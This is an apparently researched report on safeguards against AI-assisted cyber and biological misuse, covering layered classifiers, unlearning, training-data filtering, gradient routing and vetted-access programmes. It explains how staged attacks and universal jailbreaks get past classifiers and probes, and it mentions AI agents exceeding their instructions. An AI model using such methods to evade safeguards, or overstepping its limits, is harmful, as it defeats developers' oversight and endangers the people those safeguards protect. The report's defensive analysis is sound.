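McKenzie, Tucker and colleagues (2025), from FAR.AI, AISI and other institutions, showed in *STACK* that this is a practical problem. They built layered classifiers that stopped every attack in an initial test on requests for help with catastrophic misuse. When they attacked the layers in stages, 71% of attacks succeeded. Attacks developed without access to the target system still succeeded 33% of the time. The researchers concluded that developers should add specific protections against staged attacks.

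One such protection would be to reveal less about why the system blocked a request, but this would mean being less open with honest users. Users learn which model they are relying on from Fable 5's notice that Opus 4.8 is answering, but attackers also learn from it that the classifier has fired. Anthropic can partly compensate by treating repeated blocks as a sign of an attack, which is another reason the approach depends on monitoring.

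Adding a second component does not always make a system harder to jailbreak. In the design that Fable 5 and Opus 5 use, the classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so an attacker who gets past the probe avoids the classifier too. If the probe misses 1% of attacks and the classifier misses 10% of those it receives, together they miss 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 10.9%, slightly more than the classifier would miss alone. Anthropic accepts this weakness because the probe makes the system much cheaper to run, and limits it by having the probe escalate far more traffic than the system finally blocks.

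A new layer helps most when it relies on different information from the existing ones. Two classifiers trained on the same examples to judge the same text are much more likely to fail together. The probe and the classifier complement each other on escalated exchanges partly because the probe uses the model's activations and the classifier uses the text. A review of an account's history adds information from other exchanges, so it may reveal a recognisable pattern over a month even when a disguise works on every individual request.

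## The view that the capability should be kept out of the model

A jailbreak can only bring out a skill that the model already has. On this view, developers should therefore put less effort into filters and more into training models that never acquire the dangerous skill. Kyle O'Brien, a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that a model which does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one, even if it never refuses.

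Refusal training leaves the skill in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, cites research that compares this training to a "wrapper".

Developers could try to erase the skill from a finished model, remove the text that teaches it from the training data, or confine it during training to a part of the network that they can later delete. Most of the published experiments concern biology and use small models.

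### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge. To test it, researchers need questions that detect dangerous knowledge without spreading it. In 2024 Li and colleagues published a benchmark of such questions, WMDP. Its biology questions cover facts related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so guessing should score about 25%. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

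Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method called RMU. It trains the model so that text on the dangerous subject produces activations close to a random pattern, while activations for other text stay the same. The model then does badly on the dangerous subject and about as well as before on everything else.

The lost knowledge comes back quickly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used RMU to remove biology from a small model, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a limited set of texts, half of them about biology. After 50 steps, it predicted biology text as well as a model that had not undergone unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, circuit breaking, and found that even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid it. A company that fine-tuned such a model for a harmless purpose could therefore remove the safeguard by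 accident.

Outsiders can freely fine-tune only open-weight models, but these results matter for hosted models too. A skill that returns after 50 steps of fine-tuning was probably still in the network, so a prompt might also elicit it. Shilov and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which researchers recovered supposedly unlearned material by using jailbreaks or rephrasing their questions.

### Removing the text that teaches it

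Erasing knowledge from a trained model works poorly, so researchers have turned to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text with most of the material on dangerous biology removed.

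According to EleutherAI, the filter started with a blocklist of about 6,000 terms that seldom appear outside discussions of the subject. About 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the strictest version of the filter, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, used for the last part of training, they used a small classifier to choose which of the flagged documents to keep. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

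The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP test in which models rated each answer without seeing the others. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but slightly higher than models with circuit breaking. Their general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense did not noticeably decline.

Filtering did much better than unlearning when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about dangerous biology, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But this attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a determined attacker could easily continue. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000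 to produce. Such data may be easier to obtain in cybersecurity, where researchers routinely publish flaws and the code that demonstrates them.

Anthropic's own experiment had a weaker effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models with and without it. They describe the models only as medium-sized. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed

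(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of the model's advantage over chance. The researchers found no significant loss in code, prose or general knowledge. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject to begin with, however, and two thirds of that little survived.

Chen and colleagues also found it hard to judge a filter in advance. A large model that followed written instructions was the most accurate of the six classifiers they compared on artificial test documents. When they added it as a second check on their chosen classifier, the trained model's score on dangerous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

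One reason for errors is that a harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

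They measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown in learning. If a filtered model trained with compute C predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less compute, C′, the slowdown is C/C′. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token filtering and about 30-fold with document filtering. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little ability in biology but no measurable ability in more distant subjects. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered model, so developers can combine filtering with refusal training.

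The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter a frontier model's training data. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that such experiments are expensive, prone to error and slow to give results. Testing a filter properly means training a model from scratch, and few organisations can afford to do that twice at frontier scale for a comparison.

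### Confining it to a removable part

Filters miss some dangerous text and remove some harmless text. Shilov and colleagues calculate that the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it removed was relevant. A less aggressive filter would keep more harmless text but also more dangerous text.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to avoid this choice. The developer trains the model on all the data, directs the dangerous knowledge into a small set of parameters, and then deletes those parameters. Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version, selective gradient masking, and tested it by removing biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on English Wikipedia.

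They first reserved a small part of each layer of the network for biology. Call the reserved parameters θ_f and the others θ_r. At each step of training, a model computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust every parameter so as to predict the current text better. For an article labelled as biology, the researchers kept the adjustments to θ_f and set the others to zero:

(g_f, g_r) → (g_f, 0)

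They switched θ_f off for a sample of articles labelled as other subjects, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained on the remaining articles normally. After training, they set θ_f to zero, which removed whatever it had learned.

This can work even when some biology articles have the wrong label. Once the reserved parameters hold most of the model's knowledge of biology, they change the most when the model trains on more of it, whatever the label. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect by trying to remove Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. If they had used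 a filter that missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at any given level of general knowledge, even when the filter also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the biology knowledge, the same as with that strict filter and seven times as many as with RMU. The method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

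These models are tiny by current standards and too weak to answer WMDP questions meaningfully, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. The results are good evidence that a network can confine its knowledge of a subject to one part of itself, but weak evidence about what happens to a practical skill in a model thousands of times larger.

### Why cybersecurity is harder

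Subjects such as Spanish, medicine and biology have their own vocabulary, so a classifier can recognise them fairly easily. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that a model learns from a small share of its training documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering is more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

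Offensive cyber skill does not fit neatly into either group. Writing an exploit takes some specialised knowledge, such as how attackers have defeated particular protections, and a filter could probably remove much of that. But it also takes skills that any good programmer needs, such as understanding how programs use memory and working out how a program will handle unexpected input. A filter that removed only writing about attacks would leave these general skills in place, while one broad enough to remove them would probably make the model a poor programmer. Rathi and Radford, who are otherwise optimistic about filtering, acknowledge that dual-use information is hard to filter well.

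Anthropic has tried to separate coding ability from cyber capabilities in commercial models. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released soon after announcing Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports large gains in programming over Opus 4.6. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising the system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the two models' cyber skill to be similar. Coding ability can apparently rise for one generation without much change in cyber skill, but a single pair of models cannot show whether Anthropic's efforts were the reason.

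### What Opus 5 could do without cyber training

Anthropic took a simpler approach with its next models. Willison quotes the launch announcement for Claude Opus 5, in which the company says it "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. This is milder than filtering. Anthropic did not have the model practise finding and exploiting flaws, but the model could still read about security in its pretraining data and still practised ordinary programming.

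Anthropic nevertheless found that Opus 5 was far better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 and, in some respects, close to Mythos 5. These are the main results from the system card, all with safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Working exploits for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
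| Open-source targets in which the model found at least a memory-safety crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets in which it gained full control of the program's execution | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws in open-source software, in a test with about 830 starting points and no hints. It was much worse at turning them into exploits. Finding flaws is close to ordinary code review, so it makes sense that general training would improve that skill most.

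AISI's tests of early versions of the model were less reassuring. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in 8 of 10 attempts. On a newer range with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, further than any previous model, though on average it got less far than Mythos 5. AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, poorly secured networks they already had access to.

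These findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because the tests require different skills. AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can often use these without writing a difficult new exploit, but has to plan, keep track of many steps and recover from mistakes. Training a model to do long office or programming tasks also trains it in these skills. Leaving cyber tasks out of training may therefore limit attacks on well-protected software more than attacks on the small organisations that are easiest to break into.

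### Whether the skill comes back with general ability

Anthropic did not train Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cyber tasks. It says the weaker Sonnet 5 was not optimised for cyber capabilities and that its skill in this area "likely emerges from its general capabilities". Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits in the V8 test. The comparison is rough, but if general progress alone can explain the rise from zero to Opus 5's 99, leaving out cyber training would only delay the skill by about a generation.

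The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to interpret, because the two are similar in general ability. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of economically useful tasks, against 60 for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 is worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, so something more specific than general ability must contribute. Targeted training is an obvious candidate.

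Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic trained the Mythos models specifically for cyber skill. An earlier DeepLearning.AI article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, states that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks and that its skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) raises the opposite suspicion, that the jump came from serious reinforcement learning on cyber tasks, in which the model practises and the developer rewards success. This is an outsider's guess. If it is right, developers can prevent the next jump by leaving out that practice, but if the jump came from general progress, they would have to hold back abilities that customers are paying for.

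Comparing released models cannot settle this, because they may differ in size, training data and much else. A proper test would train the same large model twice, once with security material and once without, and compare the two versions on both exploit writing and ordinary programming. Until a developer publishes such a test at frontier scale, the Opus 5 results suggest only that leaving out cyber training may weaken exploit writing considerably but still leaves a model that can do serious harm. Anthropic evidently agrees, since it gave Opus 5 nearly the same classifiers as Fable 5.

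### What a user can supply in the prompt

Even if a developer removes some knowledge completely, a user may be able to supply it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions on dangerous biology that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had read the relevant abstract. The filtered models did badly on these questions unless the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, because it disrupted the model's handling of the subject wherever the information came from. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

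The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage, or has a search tool that can, may not need the model to read it. This answer is reasonable for isolated facts but less convincing when the difficulty lies in applying them, since a capable model could read a technical manual and then do the work. Rathi and Radford suggest that such a model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, giving classifiers more text in which to detect the misuse.

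In cybersecurity, the prompt nearly always contains much of what the model needs. A user looking for a flaw supplies the program, and in the V8 test the model received both the vulnerable version and the patch. A model can work from these even if it has never read about the flaw. Removing facts from the training data therefore protects less here than in biology, where an attacker may not know which facts are missing.

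### What defenders would lose

Removing a skill takes it away from everyone. In the biology experiments, researchers found little damage to neighbouring subjects, but they did not measure what legitimate users would lose, such as a vaccine researcher who needs exactly the virology that the filter removes. For security work, the loss could be large because defenders also need working exploits. Attackers, meanwhile, might still get the skill from an open-weight model.

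Developers could reduce the loss by making two versions of a model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could filter first and later teach the missing material to a separate version for trusted users. They expect the later training to be fairly cheap for the developer, though still expensive for an attacker. With selective gradient masking, a single training run produces both versions, one with the reserved parameters and one without.

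This would be a stronger separation than the one between Fable 5, the public model, and Mythos 5, the restricted one, because someone who got past every safeguard on Fable 5 would have the full abilities of Mythos 5. If the public version lacked the parameters that held the skill, a jailbreak would give an attacker much less. That depends on whether training can confine exploit writing to a few parameters, as it did with Spanish and biology. Exploit writing is likely to be harder to confine because it draws on so much ordinary programming.

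## The view that the capability should go only to vetted users

Attackers and defenders can send a model exactly the same request, so people who hold this view want developers to check who is asking instead of trying to infer intent from the text. Suppliers of explosives already do this by asking to see a licence, no matter how plausible the customer's explanation is.

Suppose 10,000 people want help writing exploits, and 100 of them are attackers. A developer that refuses everyone turns away 9,900 defenders. If it instead vets them and admits 60% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers, it helps 5,940 defenders and two attackers. Those two could still do serious damage, because they would have a model with few restrictions. The case for vetting therefore depends on how many attackers get in and how soon the developer can cut them off.

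Vetting does not make a public model harder to jailbreak, and an attacker who defeats Fable 5's safeguards does not need to apply for Mythos 5. Vetting helps indirectly, because a developer can block more in the public version if legitimate specialists can use the vetted one. Without such safeguards, vetting can protect a capability only if there is no public version, as with Mythos Preview.

### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's verification programme

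In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations responsible for critical software. They used it to search their own code. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose them by how much harm an attack on their code could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

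A week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic still thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release of such a model. Until that release, vetting users had been a substitute for adequate safeguards.

Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals, which at first covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it split the programme into three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and have weaker blocking classifiers than the public gets, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The security company Cycode, which joined the programme, reports that Anthropic can lift its blocks on high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting flaws, for approved users, but keeps its blocks on prohibited work, such as writing ransomware.

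The newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same model as Fable 5.2 without the cyber and biology safeguards. Organisations can apply for access through the cyber programme or a similar one for the life sciences. Large business customers can also use the model through Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches. Companies cannot get the model for general software work.

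### OpenAI's tiers and GPT-5.6-Cyber

OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026), and by August had turned it into two tiers of its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer safeguards that screen cyber requests, for work such as code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red added models trained specifically for security research and testing. Many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

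The new Red model in August was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less and to perform better on some specialised tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often its models responded to a set of advanced requests, including ones to develop chains of exploits or to get around a login:

| Model and type of access | Share of advanced requests completed |
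|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference, because Sol's own training leads it to refuse nearly all such requests. OpenAI therefore had to train a different version of the model to serve these users.

The test measures willingness more than skill, and the two models are much closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark. On a harder benchmark, Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 steps, and it also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws. Approved users mainly gain a model that will do what they ask, so anyone who got past Sol's refusals would have much of the skill that OpenAI reserves for approved users.

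GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the model outperforms the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. That was more than five times as many as they had exploited with Sol in July, and 588 of the flaws were new. Google has a comparable scheme, the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards.

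OpenAI has tightened its rules as its models have improved. According to its current help page, OpenAI reduces refusals at the Blue tier for GPT-5.6 Sol, but requires Red approval for GPT-6.2 Astra and a further, separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Only organisations can apply for Red. After approval, an administrator must still turn on access for particular staff or projects.

### A proposal to check credentials by subject

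These schemes mostly approve a customer for a broad field of work. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a more precise scheme, in which a user's credentials determine which subjects a model will discuss. Experts would divide each field into categories by risk and decide what proof of identity or training each category requires. In the paper's biology example, anyone could ask about basic facts, but users would have to verify their identity to see protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and would need a biosafety certificate to ask about viral surface proteins.

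While the model is answering, the system would check which category the answer falls into and whether the user has the right credentials. If the user doesn't have them, the system could refuse and tell the user what proof to provide. If it was unsure of the category, it could let the answer continue but record it for review.

Wybitul argues that if developers ask for credentials only where they would otherwise refuse, some users gain access and nobody loses anything. It is harder to decide whether to require credentials for questions that models now answer freely. Doing so would obstruct attackers who split a harmful project into ordinary questions, but it would also inconvenience everyone else who asks those questions. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The share would be far higher for software, since ordinary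 programming is one of the main uses of these models.

The system needs a way to recognise the category of an answer, and Wybitul considers three. A developer could train a separate model for each combination of permissions, but might then have to maintain dozens. It could use classifiers like those that guard current models, but attackers can sometimes evade these classifiers. The most original suggestion is to store each sensitive subject in its own small module inside the model. When a question about virology activated the virology module, software outside the model would detect this and check the user's permissions. An attacker who avoided the check by keeping the module inactive would also lose access to the knowledge stored in it.

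To build such modules, a developer would first remove the sensitive knowledge from a model, then train a new model to imitate the result while using gradient routing to direct each sensitive subject into its own module. Wybitul called this method "entirely theoretical" in 2025. Shilov and colleagues tested a related idea by confining biology to reserved parameters in a small model, but they deleted those parameters instead of switching them on for approved users. Like filtering, the method would probably work less well for exploit writing than for biology.

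Developers have adopted simpler parts of the proposal. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into categories and blocks fewer of them for approved customers. It also has separate programmes for security and biology. OpenAI maintains separate models for approved users, which is manageable because it has only a few access levels.

### Restricting what the models have found

Developers can also restrict access to a model's discoveries. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or naming the affected algorithms.

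Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two attacks its researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other applied to a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at public cryptanalysis. The world is already replacing its older algorithms with post-quantum ones, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and public attacks show which of the new ones deserve confidence.

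The December findings are different because people depend on the affected cryptography now. A software company can often patch an ordinary flaw within days, but every organisation that uses a weak algorithm has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to still be replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, even after bringing the work forward by several years. If they had published their methods, attackers could have started work long before most defenders were ready. Most defenders can also act without the details, since the post-quantum standards use different mathematics and the advice is to adopt them as soon as possible.

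However, secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to judge the danger. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two assessments. It also objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The joint statement mentions no review by outside cryptographers, although a few could examine the findings in confidence without giving attackers much help.

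The companies also cannot count on secrecy for long. If two laboratories found such weaknesses within months of each other, a third may do so too, and the companies point out in their statement that not all laboratories are American. A sufficiently capable model might also find the same weaknesses for anyone who asked. Keeping them secret therefore depends partly on model safeguards, which vetting was supposed to make less important, so both companies are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

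### When an approved account falls into the wrong hands

Even if a developer vets every applicant carefully, someone may steal an approved account or borrow one from a colleague. Before the June dispute, a foreign entity had apparently gained access to Mythos even though access was restricted.

The risk grows with the number of approved users. If each organisation has a probability p of losing control of its access in a given year, and these losses are independent, the chance of at least one loss among n organisations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, the chance is about 18% for 200 organisations, roughly the size of Glasswing in June. For 200,000 organisations, the expected number of losses is about 200 a year.

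Developers have responded with stricter account security. Since 1 September OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, physical devices without which a stolen password is of little use. Customers who connect their own software to GPT-6 Cyber can connect only from approved internet addresses. OpenAI also bars customers from reselling their access or building it into products for others. These measures should stop many thieves, but they do much less against a dishonest employee of an approved company.

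Monitoring is also harder for approved accounts. On an ordinary account, repeated attempts to write exploits are a warning sign, but an approved security researcher may do this every day, so the developer has to look for subtler signs, such as work on a target that has no connection to the customer.

Still, a stolen account is easier to deal with than a universal jailbreak. The developer can cut off the thief by closing the account, but anyone who learns of a jailbreak can use it until the developer finds a fix.

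An honest user can also cause harm if an AI agent with reduced safeguards goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges this risk and advises customers to run such agents in isolated environments and specify which systems the agents may access. According to *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI trained that model to stay within the limits researchers set.

### What an identity check can establish

Wybitul says that checking a user's identity with existing commercial services costs less than $2. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic requires a government identity document and a live selfie for some features. An identity check may deter an attacker who fears arrest, and it gives investigators a name after an attack, but it doesn't show what the user intends to do.

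Nationality is harder to check, as Anthropic found in June 2026, especially when the customer is an organisation. The developer may know the company but not every employee who uses its account.

Professional credentials are better evidence of a person's purpose, but they suit some fields better than others. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already need official approval, which a developer could ask to see. Security research has no widely required licence, and many capable researchers work alone. Wybitul also warns that relying on certificates available only in some countries would exclude legitimate researchers elsewhere, and suggests approving them manually in the meantime.

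Even a vetted user may lack permission to test a particular system. OpenAI makes its customers promise to work only on systems they own or have explicit authority to test. A developer could verify some of these promises. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, already do something similar by asking an applicant to place a specified file on the site. This would work for a company's own servers, but not for open-source code, which anyone may legitimately download and study.

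### Small defenders

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, all chosen because many people depended on their software. A local clinic or a volunteer who maintains a small software library would not have qualified.

Supporters of restricted access can answer that much of the benefit spreads anyway. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. This is a good answer for widely used software, provided the fixes arrive. Anthropic says that defenders are now held back by verifying, reporting and patching flaws, rather than by finding them. Such updates also do not help much with software that an organisation wrote for itself, or with weak passwords and badly configured networks.

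The programmes have become more open since June. Anthropic's verification programme now accepts applications from subscribers to any paid plan, including individual ones, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Anthropic also made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, so customers can have the model scan their code without getting unrestricted use of it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits.

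Money will not help a researcher who is ineligible, though. Independent specialists can apply for Daybreak Blue but generally not for Red, the only tier at which OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Keeping individuals out of Red leaves fewer accounts to protect, but it also excludes some of the people best able to use the model well.

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without adequate safeguards. If so, restricting access gives defenders a temporary head start, and those still waiting for approval when it ends will benefit little from it. This is a reason to widen access quickly.

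### Who decides who is legitimate

For now, developers make most decisions about access themselves. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion leaves much to OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI also says that buying its products does not guarantee approval, which is some protection against selling access to whoever pays most.

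The developers nevertheless have commercial interests in who gets access. Shao reports that OpenAI regards security as an important way to increase sales to businesses. Glasswing's launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and a smaller competitor without the same model would be at a disadvantage. An applicant who suspects improper favouritism has no independent body to appeal to, though none of this shows that a developer has favoured anyone improperly.

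Vetting also gives developers more information about their customers. Wybitul warns that linking people's real identities to their requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. These risks are serious in security work, where a researcher's prompts may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic has required members of its verification programme to let it keep their data, which helps it detect misuse but also creates a valuable target for thieves.

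Governments could take over some of the decisions, and the US government has already begun to. In June 2026 it approved which organisations could regain access to Mythos 5, and OpenAI told officials which partners would get the limited preview of GPT-5.6, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Officials have no product to sell, and they may know of threats that a company does not. But they may favour domestic companies, or shut out a developer or customer they are in dispute with. A foreign hospital also has even less influence over the US government than over a supplier.

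Wybitul's proposal would reduce this discretion by relying on credentials that other institutions already issue. A researcher with the right certificate would not have to persuade each developer separately. Until security research has such credentials, developers could at least publish their full criteria, explain rejections, and let an outside panel hear appeals.

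## Are safeguards becoming harder to break?

Much of the disagreement about jailbreaks is about how much effort it takes to find one. If developers can keep increasing that effort, then patching and layered safeguards are working, even if some jailbreak always exists. If jailbreaks remain easy to find, developers have more reason to keep dual-use capabilities out of public models or reserve them for vetted users. Several organisations have tried to measure the effort required, and their results at first appear to contradict one another.

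### From ten minutes to seven hours

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has one of the longest public records of testing safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published in December, summarises two years of work on more than 30 systems. To illustrate the trend towards safeguards that are harder to break, it compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each model answer requests about biological misuse. On the earlier model this took 10 minutes, because a publicly known technique still worked, and the model then complied with 98% of the requests. On the later model it took more than seven hours and a new, more complex technique, which worked on 89% of them. AISI put the increase in expert effort at about 40-fold and expected that a novice would need far longer.

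Part of this increase probably came from ordinary patching. For the earlier model, the red-teamers spent ten minutes finding and applying a public technique, whereas for the later model they had to invent one. This is a real gain, because many would-be attackers can only copy existing techniques. But the comparison covers only two models, and in *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI called attack time a "pretty rough metric" that the team hoped to improve on. AISI had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, including the ones that took longest.

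Progress was very uneven. On one model, the red-teamers needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. On two recent models from different developers, they needed 30 minutes for one and five hours for the other to jailbreak the same biological requests. AISI explains that developers build some safeguard layers only for particular subjects, and that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend without obstructing legitimate work. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, so the same models probably resisted cyber jailbreaks less well than the biology figures suggest.

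### Investment matters more than intelligence

Davies sees little evidence that models have become harder to jailbreak mainly because they have become more capable. Some people had hoped this would happen, since a more capable model might recognise that someone was manipulating it. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of general capability, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. More capable models were slightly more resistant, but differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies concedes that GPQA is a flawed measure of capability.

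Greater capability can help an attacker, because a strong model may understand a disguised request that a weaker monitor misses. AISI attributes most of the improvement to developers' spending on safety training, real-time monitoring and quick fixes for universal jailbreaks.

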